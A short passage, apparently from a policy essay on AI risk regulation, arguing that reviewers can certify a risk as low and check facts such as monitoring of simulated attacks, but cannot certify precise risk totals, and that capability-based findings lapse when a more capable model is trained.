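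Reviewers can currently certify that a risk appears low and explain why. They can also check particular facts that affect recoverability, such as whether a company's monitoring catches simulated attacks or whether a power grid still works under manual control. They can't certify a total as precise as 0.105 percent. If a risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that finding expires when the developer trains a more capable one. The regulator would then need a new assessment before the developer used the new model, even partway through the budget year.
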